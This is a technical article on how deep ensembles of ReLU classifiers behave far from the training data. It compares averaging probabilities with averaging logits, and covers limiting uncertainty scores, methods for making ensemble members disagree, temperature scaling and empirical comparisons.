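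A more realistic model keeps the draws independent but makes some classes more likely than others. For a given ray, let q be the probability that a network trained from a fresh random start votes for class A there. The M members of a deep ensemble are trained independently, so A's vote share estimates q with a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/M). If q is 0.8, the standard error is 0.18 for five members and 0.07 for thirty. As the number of members grows, the vote share converges to q, not to 1/C. Adding members makes the vote share finer-grained and less variable, but it doesn't make networks from the same training procedure more likely to disagree.

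Small ensembles can also fail to show disagreement that a larger sample of networks would reveal. If q is 0.8, one network in five would predict against A, but all five members of an ensemble would still predict A with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. About a third of five-member ensembles would therefore reach full confidence on this ray, only because of the random starts they used.

### Directions fall into cones of constant vote

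A member's slopes along a direction v are the outputs at v of the same network without its biases, so multiplying v by a positive number does not change the member's vote. The directions in which a member votes for a given class therefore form a cone, a set that contains the whole ray from the origin through each of its points.

There are finitely many of these cones. Scaling an input does not change which units of the bias-free network are active, so each of the network's finitely many linear regions is a cone. Within one region, every slope is a linear function of v. Class k wins where its slope exceeds each of the other C − 1 slopes, and each of these conditions selects a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. The part of the region where k wins is the intersection of the region with these half-spaces, so it is also a convex cone. Overlaying the cones of all M members divides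 the directions into smaller cones, still finite in number, and no member changes its vote inside any of them. These cones cover all directions except the boundaries, where some member has a tie, and the rare regions where a member has identical largest slopes throughout.

The limiting confidence is thus a step function of direction. Crossing a boundary usually switches one member's vote from one class to another, which changes the largest share by 1/M or not at all.

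In two dimensions the cones are sectors. For example, suppose three members have two classes and purely linear logits. Each has a straight decision boundary through the origin, one vertical and the other two tilted 20 degrees to the left and right of it. Each member predicts A to the right of its boundary and B to the left, so all three would agree on training data clustered around (3, 0) and (−3, 0). They agree throughout a 140-degree sector on each side. In the 40-degree sectors at the top and bottom, two members predict one class and the third predicts the other. Except on the boundaries, the limiting confidence is therefore 1 for 280 of the 360 degrees and 2/3 for the other 80.

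Plots by Ulmer and Cinà for ensembles trained on the two half-moons are consistent with this. Uncertainty is nearly constant over large open-ended areas and changes mainly along the decision boundaries of the individual members. The size of the cones where all members agree depends on how the members were produced.

### Entropy and mutual information

Confidence records only the largest vote share. With five members, a split of three, one and one gives the same limiting confidence as a split of three and two, although the votes are more scattered. Predictive entropy takes all the classes into account. For averaged probabilities pᵢ it is

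H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where a class with zero probability contributes zero. It is lowest, at 0, when one class has all the probability and highest, at ln C, when the prediction is uniform. Ulmer (2024), in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, gives the extremes this way round, correcting a sentence in the earlier paper with Cinà that has them reversed.

Entropy is a continuous function of the probabilities, and these tend to the vote shares, so

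H(p) → H(v) = −Σᵢ vᵢ ln vᵢ.

For five members, the limiting entropy of the averaged prediction is 0 nats if they all agree, 0.673 if they split three-two, and 0.950 if they split three-one-one. With ten classes, the highest possible value for five members is ln 5, about 1.61, compared with 2.30 for a uniform prediction.

Mutual information is meant to isolate the part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the right weights. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' own predictions:

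I = H(Σₘ πₘpₘ) − Σₘ πₘH(pₘ),

where pₘ is member m's list of class probabilities. The usual name for the second term is data uncertainty, because it is large when the members agree that an input is ambiguous. If every member gives two classes 0.5 each, for instance, the total entropy is 0.693, all of it is data uncertainty, and the mutual information is zero.

Along a ray without ties, every member's prediction becomes one-hot, so its entropy goes to zero. The second term therefore vanishes, and mutual information has the same limit as predictive entropy, H(v). In the five-member example, the three quantities change as follows.

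| α | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.893 | 0.671 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 0.669 | 0.353 | 0.316 |
| 5 | 0.508 | 0.033 | 0.476 |
| limit | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

The total uncertainty falls by more than half along this ray, while the mutual information rises from zero to the same final value. The ensemble therefore appears to grow more certain with distance if we plot total uncertainty, but less certain if we plot mutual information.

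The variance of the members' probabilities, averaged over the classes, is another common score. In the limit every member gives a class either 1 or 0, so the variance for class i is vᵢ(1 − vᵢ) and the score tends to (1 − Σᵢ vᵢ²)/C. For shares of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 this is about 0.107. Ulmer and Cinà had proved that all of these scores settle at fixed levels but did not give the levels.

Where the members are unanimous, using entropy, mutual information or variance instead of confidence does not help, because all three tend to zero, the same value they would have for an easy training example. Far from the training data, the scores also cannot show whether the classes overlap, because the data uncertainty tends to zero either way. Any uncertainty that remains in the limit comes from disagreement between the members.

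## What decides whether the members agree far from the data

Averaging probabilities lowers the limiting confidence only on rays where the members vote for different classes. A member's vote depends on its slopes in an outer region that may contain no training points, but the training loss depends only on outputs at the training points. The loss therefore affects the vote indirectly, through weights that the outer region shares with regions closer in. As a result, the votes on some rays are left to chance, while on others all accurate members must vote for the same class.

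### Equally good members can vote differently

Suppose the members classify a single input x as A or B, and the training inputs lie between −3 and 3. One member's margin in favour of A is 2x, and another's is 2x − 5·max(0, x − 4). The two members have identical outputs on every training input and therefore the same training loss. Beyond x = 4, the second margin is 20 − 3x, which is negative from about x = 6.7 onwards, so there the second member predicts B while the first still predicts A.

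The extra unit in the second member is inactive on all the training data, so the loss has no gradient with respect to its weights. Training leaves those weights at their random starting values unless there is a penalty on large weights. Such reversals occur only when there is a kink outside the data, and they may be uncommon. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, predictions were already almost straight just outside the training range.

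Ordinary ensemble training does not favour members that disagree. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) prove in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* that a deep ensemble is an exact Bayesian average if the data are allowed to determine the prior. The priors that best fit the data put all their probability on parameter settings that maximise the probability of the training labels. If there are many such settings, every mixture of them is an equally good prior, whether or not its members agree.

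### Accurate members may have to agree

Now put the two classes on opposite sides of the origin, with a training point of class A at x and one of class B at −x. Suppose each member's margin is affine, w·x + c, with its own w and c. A member that classifies both points correctly satisfies

w·x + c > 0 and −w·x + c < 0.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives 2w·x > 0, so the margin's slope along αx is positive and the member votes for A. This holds for every accurate member, so the ensemble's confidence tends to 1. For example, five members with slopes of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and no intercepts have an average confidence of 0.834 at x and 0.9987 at 10x.

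ReLU networks without biases have the same problem, and the classes need not be on opposite sides. Since z(αx) = αz(x), such a network predicts the same class along the ray through x. So if every member of the ensemble classifies a training point correctly, they all predict its label along the ray through that point. They also agree in a cone around that ray, because a small enough change of direction does not change which logit is largest in any member.

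A member with biases and hidden layers can avoid this if a kink further out reverses its trend, as in 2x − 5·max(0, x − 4). If no member has such a kink, the vote is again unanimous.

The agreement of the five members adds little to the case for A on these rays, because they all extend the same trend from the same points, and there are no training examples at 1,000x to check it against. One could still defend the certainty, since the data do favour A in that direction.

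### The chance of a unanimous vote

Between these extremes, votes depend on the random start. If each member independently votes for class i with probability qᵢ along a given ray, the probability that M members are unanimous is

Σᵢ qᵢᴹ.

With two classes and q = (0.9, 0.1), this gives the following results.

| Members | Probability of a unanimous vote | Mean limiting confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
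| 2 | 0.82 | 0.910 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.902 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.900 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.900 |
| infinitely many | 0 | 0.9 |

Adding members makes unanimity rare, but the mean limiting confidence hardly changes after the second member. It cannot fall below the largest qᵢ, because the mean vote share of class i is qᵢ and the largest share is always at least that of class i. This bound holds even if the members are not independent. In this example, coordinating five members so that their votes conflict more often, without changing the vote probabilities, could therefore lower their mean confidence by at most 0.002.

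The probabilities also vary with direction. Suppose q is (1, 0) in half of all directions, as it would be around well-fitted training points, and (0.5, 0.5) in the rest. On average, five members are unanimous in 53% of directions, and thirty members are still unanimous in 50%.

### What sets the vote probabilities

A simple model shows why a large spread between members is not enough. Suppose that the slope of the margin varies across random starts like a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A member votes for A when its slope is positive, so

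q_A = Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A ratio μ/σ of 0 gives q_A = 0.5, a ratio of 1 gives 0.84 and a ratio of 2 gives 0.977. At αx the standard deviation of the margins is about ασ, so their variance grows without limit. But their mean grows like αμ, and the ratio stays the same. A variance that rises with distance is therefore compatible with near-unanimous votes.

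Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trace the variance between members to two sources. In their approximation for wide networks, a trained network's output is its random initial output plus a correction, and a kernel determines how errors at the training points affect the correction at other inputs. Both the initial output and the kernel differ between members. They trained 300 networks, each with one hidden layer of 512 ReLUs, to fit values of 1 and −1 at points arranged in a star. The variance from the initial outputs followed the distance to the data points. The variance from the kernel followed the angle to them and was lower at small angles, as one would expect if members agree most in directions that contain data.

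Neither source of variance, the initial outputs or the kernel, is reliably better for distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the probability that an unfamiliar image has a higher variance than a familiar one; guessing would give 0.5. For five networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing, this probability was 0.974 with both sources varying, 0.988 with only the initial outputs varying and 0.924 with only the kernel varying. For convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the probabilities were 0.557, 0.455 and 0.554, in the same order.

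Wider networks tend to disagree less. Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles on handwritten digits with networks of increasing width. At 128 times the original width, accuracy had barely changed, but the mean mutual information on pictures of clothing had fallen from 0.228 to 0.110. Detection of the clothing still improved slightly, because the mutual information on digits fell too. Kirsch suggests that disagreement vanishes at infinite width, where every random start would lead to the same function. This holds only if the initial outputs are zero or have been subtracted. In the formula of Kobayashi and colleagues, the variance from the initial outputs remains at infinite width. In Kirsch's measurements, the mutual information on clothing levelled off at about 0.11 over the three largest widths.

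There is also reason to doubt that disagreement measures a shortage of data. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study regression models with random, fixed hidden units and trained output weights. They prove that the average of infinitely many such models equals a single infinitely wide one, provided that each has more hidden units than there are training points. The variance between members is therefore the expected squared change in a member's prediction from making it infinitely wide. In their experiments with ReLUs, this variance differed substantially from the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty. The proof requires slightly smoother units than exact ReLUs, and it does not cover networks whose hidden layers learn. Still, it suggests that members may agree because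 extra width would not change their predictions much, rather than because there is data nearby.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to ensembles. It separates uncertainty due to training randomness from uncertainty due to the choice of training sample. In its experiments, training randomness accounts for most of the uncertainty, and deep ensembles capture that part closely. But neither kind of randomness helps where the classes lie on opposite sides of the origin. A resampled training set still has the two classes on the same sides, so accurate affine members still agree.

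Members that share most of their weights can behave almost like a single member. BatchEnsemble saves memory this way. Its members share the same weight matrices and differ only in how they scale each layer's inputs and outputs. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared four such members with a deep ensemble of four small networks on handwritten digits. The separately trained networks disagreed substantially on unfamiliar data, while the BatchEnsemble members hardly disagreed. The formula for independent votes would badly underestimate how often members like these are unanimous.

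### Does a fixed level of uncertainty prevent detection?

Ulmer and Cinà reach a more general negative conclusion about an ensemble's uncertainty scores as a single feature grows. They assume, as they do for one network, that each member's matrix V has no zero entries in its outer region. Every logit then goes to plus or minus infinity.

From this they derive Proposition 1, that the gradient of a single network's class probabilities with respect to the input tends to zero. Lemma 4 extends the result to averages. The gradient of an average is the average of the members' gradients, so it vanishes if every member's gradient does. Theorem 1 covers four scores: the largest class probability, the variance of the members' probabilities, predictive entropy and mutual information. The proof shows that the gradient of each score vanishes, from which they conclude that the score converges to a fixed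 value.

The conclusion is correct, but the proof has gaps. Proposition 1 fails when two classes share the largest slope. For example, if the logits are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, V has no zero entries, but the margin stays at 2x₂ as x₁ grows. At x₂ = 0.5, the probability of the first class therefore stays at 0.731, and its derivative with respect to x₂ stays at 0.39. Proposition 2 excludes this case by ruling out duplicates in the relevant column of V.

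A vanishing gradient also does not imply convergence. The derivative of sin(ln α) tends to zero, but the function keeps oscillating between −1 and 1. For ReLU networks, convergence follows from the explicit limit in the outer region, which exists for every member, even when slopes tie or entries of V are zero. The averaged probabilities therefore converge, and so do all four scores. The theorem does not require the gradients or the assumption about zeros.

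Far from the data, the average probability of each class approaches the share of members that vote for it. Ulmer and Cinà do not determine this limit, and the averaged prediction need not be confident. If the members split three to two, the top class gets a probability near 0.6, which is low enough for many detectors to flag the input at any sufficiently large distance.

Ulmer and Cinà argue that the models cannot tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones because a fixed level of certainty extends beyond the data. They expect a reliable detector to become more uncertain as inputs move away. But all four scores are bounded, so a score that rose steadily with distance would also converge to a fixed level. For example, a radial basis function network without constant terms converges to the highest possible entropy, as a detector should. This weakens the step from the theorem to their conclusion,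 because a detector fails only if its final level is as low as the scores of ordinary inputs.

Suppose a detector rejects inputs when the confidence of a five-member ensemble is below 0.9. Far enough along a ray, it rejects every input if any member dissents and accepts every input if all five agree. With q = (0.9, 0.1), all five agree on 59% of rays on average, and the detector misses those rays. Ulmer and Cinà are therefore right that ensembles do not detect unfamiliar inputs reliably, but this is because the members can all agree, not because the scores converge.

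Their experiments fit this reading. They trained classifiers on 500 points from two interlocking half-moons. The single network and the members of the plain and anchored ensembles had three hidden layers of 25 units, while the Monte Carlo dropout network had four. Dropout produced the same kind of open-ended areas of constant uncertainty as the plain ensemble. In dropout's plot of mutual information, a band of low uncertainty extended well beyond the data. This band was smaller for the plain ensemble and almost absent for the anchored ensemble, whose training encourages members to differ, but even the anchored ensemble kept some areas of constant certainty. The plots cover a limited range of one two-dimensional problem, so they do not show how often members would agree in higher dimensions.

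### Training members to disagree

Several methods are designed to make members differ, but none guarantees that they disagree on every ray. For networks without biases, no method can guarantee this while keeping every member accurate, because a member that classifies a training point correctly predicts the same class everywhere on the ray from the origin through that point. With biases, members can disagree on such a ray, but these methods' training objectives do not require them to.

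Anchored ensembles change the penalty on the weights. An ordinary penalty pulls every weight towards zero. In *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018), each member j instead has its own anchor, a random setting of the weights θ_anc,j drawn from the prior, and minimises

training loss + (θ − θ_anc,j)ᵀ Γ (θ − θ_anc,j),

where Γ is a matrix that makes the penalty stronger for weights with a narrower prior. If a weight has no effect on the loss, its best value is exactly its anchor. A unit that is inactive on all the training data therefore keeps a different random contribution in each member, whereas an ordinary penalty would shrink it to zero. According to *SAE* (2022), the resulting members approximately follow the Bayesian posterior when the prior is normal. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) credits the varied anchors with capturing uncertainty where data are scarce.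 But the anchors are independent random draws, and by chance they can all lead to the same vote.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds a fixed, untrained random network to each member's output, and the trainable part learns to compensate for it on the training data. Far from that data, the compensation may be incomplete, which leaves the members with different slopes. *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Operator Networks using Randomized Priors* (2022) cites a theoretical result that the method's uncertainty is conservative and can reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. But a large variance does not guarantee that members predict different classes, since their slopes can vary widely and still all have the same sign.

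Repulsive ensembles make the members interact during training. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, start from the observation that ordinary ensembles have no guarantee of diversity. They measure the similarity of members i and j by k(wᵢ, wⱼ) = exp(−‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²/h), where w is a member's list of weights and h sets the range of the repulsion. With step size ε, the update is

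wᵢ ← wᵢ + ε[∇ log p(wᵢ | data) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)].

The gradients are with respect to wᵢ. The first term improves the fit, and the second pushes the member away from its neighbours. Members with different weights can still compute the same function, for instance if two hidden units swap places, and their predictions are then identical. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also define a version that compares outputs instead of weights. It does so on batches of training points, where accurate members can differ in confidence but hardly in predicted class. With infinitely many members, the method converges to the true posterior, which may itself favour one class on a given ray.

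*Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (2023) comes closest to acting on the slopes. It reports that repulsion between members' weights or outputs had not significantly improved on plain ensembles, and instead applies repulsion to the gradients of the outputs with respect to the input. In a ReLU network, the gradients of the logits are the rows of V. Members with different gradients can still vote for the same class. For example, a member with slopes of 2 and 1 and another with slopes of 5 and 0 both vote for the first class.

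Other methods choose inputs at which the members should differ. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) calls the diversity of plain ensembles "incidental" and describes repulsive last-layer ensembles, the subject of *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024). These have one shared network with several final layers, or heads, and penalise similarity between the heads on the chosen inputs, called repulsion samples.

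*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) creates such samples by adding noise to the training inputs, and argues that the uncertainty spreads from there into unfamiliar regions. Its penalty for member fᵢ is the average of exp(−‖fᵢ(x) − g(x)‖²/2δ²), where g is a reference network trained beforehand and δ sets the scale. If δ is 1, the reference margin is 4 and the member's margin is 8, the penalty is only 0.0003, even though both networks predict the same class. The penalty compares each member only with g, so the members could all move away from g in the same direction.

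*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) addresses disagreement between heads more directly. The method blurs 30% of the images in each training batch, trains all heads to classify the clean images correctly and maximises the heads' disagreement on the blurred ones. It measures disagreement with the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals the mutual information of an ensemble. The networks are spiking, so the ReLU theorems do not apply directly. In a ReLU network without biases, disagreement at a blurred image would continue along the whole ray through it and in a small cone around that ray. With biases, kinks farther along the ray could undo it. In both cases, training on a finite set of blurred images does not push the heads to disagree in other directions.

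*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that ensemble disagreement involves no comparison with the training inputs and that one must verify its usefulness empirically. Checking it along rays takes little compute, because a single run with the biases removed gives a member's vote far out in that direction. If the members are not unanimous in any of 1,000 random directions, the true share of unanimous directions is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. In high dimensions, however, the cones around the training points may occupy a much smaller share than that, so one should also test the directions of the training points.

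## Averaging logits: the ensemble is one ReLU network again

Vote shares appear in the limit only because the softmax is applied to each member's logits before averaging. Averaging the logits first gives the output of a single, wider ReLU network, whose confidence therefore tends to 1 along almost every ray, even where the members predict different classes.

### Placing the members side by side

Take M members with the same number of layers, and write Wₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ for the weight matrix of member m in layer k. One network can run all the members at once. Its first layer stacks their first-layer matrices on top of one another, since every member receives the same input. Its hidden units are then those of all the members, listed one member after another. In each later hidden layer the weight matrix is block-diagonal: the members' own matrices lie along the diagonal, and every other entry is zero. For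 two members, its two rows of blocks are

[Wₖ⁽¹⁾, 0] and [0, Wₖ⁽²⁾].

The zeros keep the members apart, and the ReLU acts on each entry separately, so each block computes exactly what its member would compute alone. The last layer sets the members' final matrices next to each other, each multiplied by the member's share πₘ, and adds their final biases in the same proportions. Its output is

z̄(x) = Σₘ πₘ · z(x; θₘ),

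which is the logit average. The members may have different widths. If one has fewer layers than the others, identity matrices can fill the gap after its first hidden layer, because hidden activations are never negative and the max leaves them unchanged.

Five networks with three hidden layers of 25 units each thus become one network with three hidden layers of 125 units each. Each weight matrix between its hidden layers has 15,625 entries, of which at most 3,125 are non-zero. The single-network theorem holds for any weights, so it applies to this network despite the zeros.

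Once every member is in its outer region, the slope of class i in the combined network is the mean slope

s̄ᵢ = Σₘ πₘsₘᵢ,

where sₘᵢ is member m's slope for that class. If one class has the largest mean slope, its probability tends to 1. If several classes tie, their probabilities tend to the softmax of their mean intercepts.

The theorem's condition on the rows of V now applies to the averaged matrix, and averaging can create ties that no member has. Suppose one member's margin is x and the other's is 1 − x. Their mean is 0.5 for every x, so the averaged confidence stays at 0.622 however far the input moves. Separately trained networks are unlikely to cancel this exactly.

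The members' margin slopes often partly cancel, so the ensemble becomes confident only farther out. If the slopes vary independently across random starts with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the mean of M slopes has standard deviation σ/√M. An input therefore typically has to be about 5.5 times as far out for an ensemble of 30 to be as confident as one network.

### Steep members outweigh numerous ones

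In the five-member example, where four members have slopes (2, 1, 0) and one has (0, 7, 1), the mean slopes are

(0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 7, 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1) = (1.6, 2.2, 0.2).

Class B has the largest, so the ensemble becomes certain of the class that only one member in five chose.

| α | B, averaged probabilities | B, averaged logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.395 | 0.594 |
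| 2 | 0.294 | 0.758 |
| 5 | 0.205 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.998 |
| limit | 0.2 | 1 |

In four of the members, the logit for A grows faster than the logit for B, by a slope of 1 each, or 4 in total. In the remaining member, the logit for B grows faster by a slope of 7, so the ensemble becomes certain of B. If that slope were 3, the ensemble would become certain of A, and if it were 4, A and B would tie at one half each.

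Averaging logits can even drive a class's probability to 1 when no member ranks that class first. Suppose one member's logits have slopes (10, 9, 0) and another's have slopes (0, 9, 10). The mean is (5, 9, 5), so the probability of the second class tends to 1. If we average probabilities instead, the second class tends to 0 and the other two tend to 1/2 each. On ordinary inputs, choosing the second class may well be right, since both members rank it a close second.

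A member's steepness depends partly on how it was trained, so it is not a reliable measure of evidence that would justify extra influence. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, point out that large networks can lower their training loss by magnifying their weights, which also raises their confidence. Multiplying one of two models' logits by a large enough constant makes the summed logits give the same predictions as that model alone. This problem is greatest when members are trained by different procedures, as theirs were. They also found averaged probabilities "a bit more reliable" than added logits on data that differed from the training data.

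### The geometric mean and its vetoes

The same result follows from the fact that logit averaging is a rescaled geometric mean of the members' probabilities. To find the rescaling factor G, let pₘᵢ be member m's probability for class i. By the softmax formula,

ln pₘᵢ = zₘᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(zₘⱼ),

and the last term is the same for every class. Averaging over the members gives z̄ᵢ minus a constant, and exponentiating gives

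softmaxᵢ(z̄) = (Πₘ pₘᵢ^πₘ) / G, with G = Σⱼ Πₘ pₘⱼ^πₘ.

*Spatial Lifting for Dense Prediction* (2026) derives the identity for equal weights and notes that summing the logits instead of averaging them gives a plain product, which is sharper.

In the five-member example, near-zero probabilities make the products for both A and B small. At α = 10 the dissenter gives A a probability of about e⁻⁷⁰. Raised to the power 0.2, this contributes a factor of e⁻¹⁴, so A's product is less than one millionth even though the other four members are nearly certain of A. Those four give B only about e⁻¹⁰ each, which contributes a factor of e⁻⁸, so B's product is also small but larger than A's. Dividing it by G, which is itself about e⁻⁸, gives B a probability of 0.998. When members disagree far from the data, every class has a product close to zero, and rescaling gives almost all the probability to the class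 whose product shrinks most slowly.

When one member gives a class probability 1 and another gives it 0, the formula becomes 0/0. *Every pooling rule has its world* notes that a program that returns one half there is applying a convention rather than the rule. The 0/0 can occur in practice because single-precision arithmetic rounds anything below about e⁻¹⁰³ to zero. In the five-member example, all three products are zero by α = 110 if they are computed from stored probabilities. Averaging the logits avoids this and returns B.

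The discarded number G measures disagreement among the members. Averaging logits gives the true class a log probability exactly −ln G higher than the members' mean log probability, whichever class is true. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) identifies this gain with the mean divergence from the pooled prediction to its members, and notes that the gain from averaging probabilities depends on the true outcome. Along a ray, −ln G eventually grows at a rate equal to the mean of the members' largest logit slopes minus the largest of the mean logit slopes. Here that rate is 3.0 − 2.2 = 0.8, so −ln G is about 8 at α = 10 and 80 at α = 100. If all members predict the same class, the rate is zero and −ln G tends to zero. The members' logits therefore contain an unbounded measure of disagreement that is missing from the averaged prediction.

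An ensemble can improve on its members' average loss and still have a large loss if that average is very high. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. If A is true, the logit average has a log loss of about 6 at α = 10 and 60 at α = 100, while averaged probabilities have a log loss of 0.22 at both distances. If B is true, the logit average has almost no loss, while averaged probabilities have a loss of 1.61. Averaging probabilities limits the loss for every class with at least one vote, but averaging logits limits it only for the class with the highest average logit. Neither rule limits the loss if C is true.

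### Temperature before and after averaging

Practitioners usually choose the constant T in temperature scaling to minimise the log loss on held-out data. With an ensemble, they can apply the scaling before or after averaging, and the order affects how confident the ensemble becomes far from the training data.

Dividing every member's logits by the same T before averaging changes neither limit. Each member's top class far from the data stays the same, so the vote shares do too, and the mean slopes keep their order. Only the distance at which a given prediction occurs changes. Without intercepts, the prediction at α with T = 2 equals the original prediction at α/2. At a fixed input, though, the winning class can change, as *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) notes for averaged probabilities. In the five-member example at α = 1, A leads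 B by 0.532 to 0.395, but with T = 2, B leads by 0.431 to 0.411.

Fitting a separate temperature to each member still leaves the vote shares unchanged, but it changes the members' relative steepness and so can change which class wins the logit average. If only the dissenter has T = 2, its slopes become (0, 3.5, 0.5) and the mean slopes become (1.6, 1.5, 0.1). The ensemble is still certain, but of A instead of B.

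Applying the temperature to probabilities that are already averaged does change the limit. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* recommends this order under the name "Pool-Then-Calibrate". It raises each averaged probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so along a ray

pᵢ → vᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ vⱼ^(1/T),

where vᵢ is the vote share. Shares of 0.8 and 0.2 have a ratio of 4. At T = 2 the ratio becomes 2, which gives 0.67 and 0.33. At T = 0.5 it becomes 16, which gives 0.94 and 0.06. Where averaging leaves predictions underconfident on ordinary data, correcting this requires a T below 1, which raises the confidence far from the data as well.

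No temperature helps where the vote is unanimous, because shares of 0 and 1 stay unchanged. Temperature scaling doesn't help after logit averaging either, because it only divides the mean slopes by T. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that applying a shared temperature before averaging performs comparably in practice to applying one to the averaged probabilities. Ordinary test data therefore give little reason to prefer either order, even though the two orders have different limits far from the training data.

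### Averaged weights and distilled students

Running M networks takes M times as much computation as running one, so several methods compress an ensemble into a single model. *Model soups* (2022) averages the weights of several fine-tuned copies of a model, which adds no computation at prediction time. If the copies are ReLU classifiers, the average is a ReLU classifier with the same architecture, so its confidence also tends to 1 far from the training data, under the usual conditions on its slopes.

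Averaging the members' weights and averaging their logits can produce certainty of different classes. Consider members with one hidden unit and a margin of u·max(0, wx) in favour of A. For positive x, a member with w = 4 and u = −1 has the margin −4x, and one with w = 1 and u = 3 has the margin 3x. The mean margin is −0.5x, so averaging logits gives certainty of B as x grows. Averaging weights gives w = 2.5 and u = 1, so the margin is 2.5x and the network becomes certain of A. The two methods agree when members share all their hidden layers and differ only in the last layer, because the logits are linear in that layer's weights.

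Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's predictions. Suppose the ensemble averages probabilities and settles at 0.8 for class A and 0.2 for class B along a ray. A ReLU student can match these values at any finite number of points on the ray. To keep them at all distances, its logits for A and B must have exactly equal slopes, larger than those of every other class, and A's intercept must exceed B's by ln 4, or about 1.39. To keep them on a whole cone of rays, the student generally needs identical rows of V for the two classes. There is no reason to expect training on finitely many inputs to produce such exact equality, so a student can imitate the ensemble well near the data and still become certain far away.

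A distilled student can keep much of the ensemble's improvement on ordinary data, though this is separate from how confident it becomes far from the training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) distilled eight language models into one with 300 million parameters, which kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss over the best single model of that size. These models are transformers, which the ReLU theorem does not cover.

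### Why practitioners still average logits

People who average logits mostly care about accuracy on inputs like those in the training set, where the method often does well. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, compared the two rules on a task where the network assigns a class to every pixel. They trained five networks per dataset from different random starts. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions with the Dice score, for which 100 is perfect, and calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Their results for Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, are below.

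| Prediction | Dice score | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 71.7 | 0.485 | 0.063 |
| Averaged probabilities | 78.1 | 0.377 | 0.044 |
| Averaged logits | 79.4 | 0.434 | 0.058 |
| Averaged probabilities, then temperature | 78.1 | 0.326 | 0.011 |
| Averaged logits, then temperature | 79.4 | 0.338 | 0.012 |

Averaging logits produced better regions but worse probabilities. A temperature fitted on 50 images removed most of the difference in calibration without changing the Dice scores. This is a good reason to average logits on this task. The advantage was smaller on brain scans, at 76.9 against 76.0, and absent on aerial photographs of roads, where both averaging rules scored 76.7.

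Logit averaging can also be the better calibrated rule. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* tested pairs of ImageNet networks that each saw a different photograph of the same class. When both networks had equal amounts of training data, the calibration error was 0.024 for averaged logits and 0.121 for averaged probabilities. The two photographs probably carry partly independent evidence, which justifies more confidence than an average of probabilities allows. On recordings of actors expressing emotions, the result depended on which input was weaker. In one case with a weak video network, the calibration error was 0.260 for averaged logits and 0.128 for averaged probabilities. Logit averaging was more accurate on these recordings, but calibrating each network before averaging the probabilities reduced this advantage, so differences in the scale of the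 networks' logits probably explain some of it.

The largest reported gap between averaging logits and averaging probabilities comes from a comparison in which training also differed. In *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) classified 39 speech sounds from magnetic recordings of a listener's brain, combining 100 recordings of the same sound. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for each class, was 0.641 with averaged logits and 0.113 with averaged probabilities. The logit version averaged during training as well, while the probability version trained on single recordings and averaged only afterwards. The average was also over one network's outputs for different recordings, not over ensemble members. On a task with imagined digits, averaging probabilities did better, scoring 0.526 against 0.418 for logits.

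Some reasons to average logits are more practical. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines repeated forecasts from a language model and counts a failed run as a forecast of 0.5. If four runs give 0.95 and one fails, averaging probabilities lowers the forecast by about 9 percentage points, while averaging logits lowers it by only about 4. Even so, logit averaging did not consistently beat the arithmetic mean in that paper. Kim and colleagues average logits without testing the alternative, so the success of their ensembles is not evidence for either rule.

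None of these experiments tests inputs farther and farther along a ray, so the measured advantages do not affect the proof that predictions from averaged logits become certain far from the training data.

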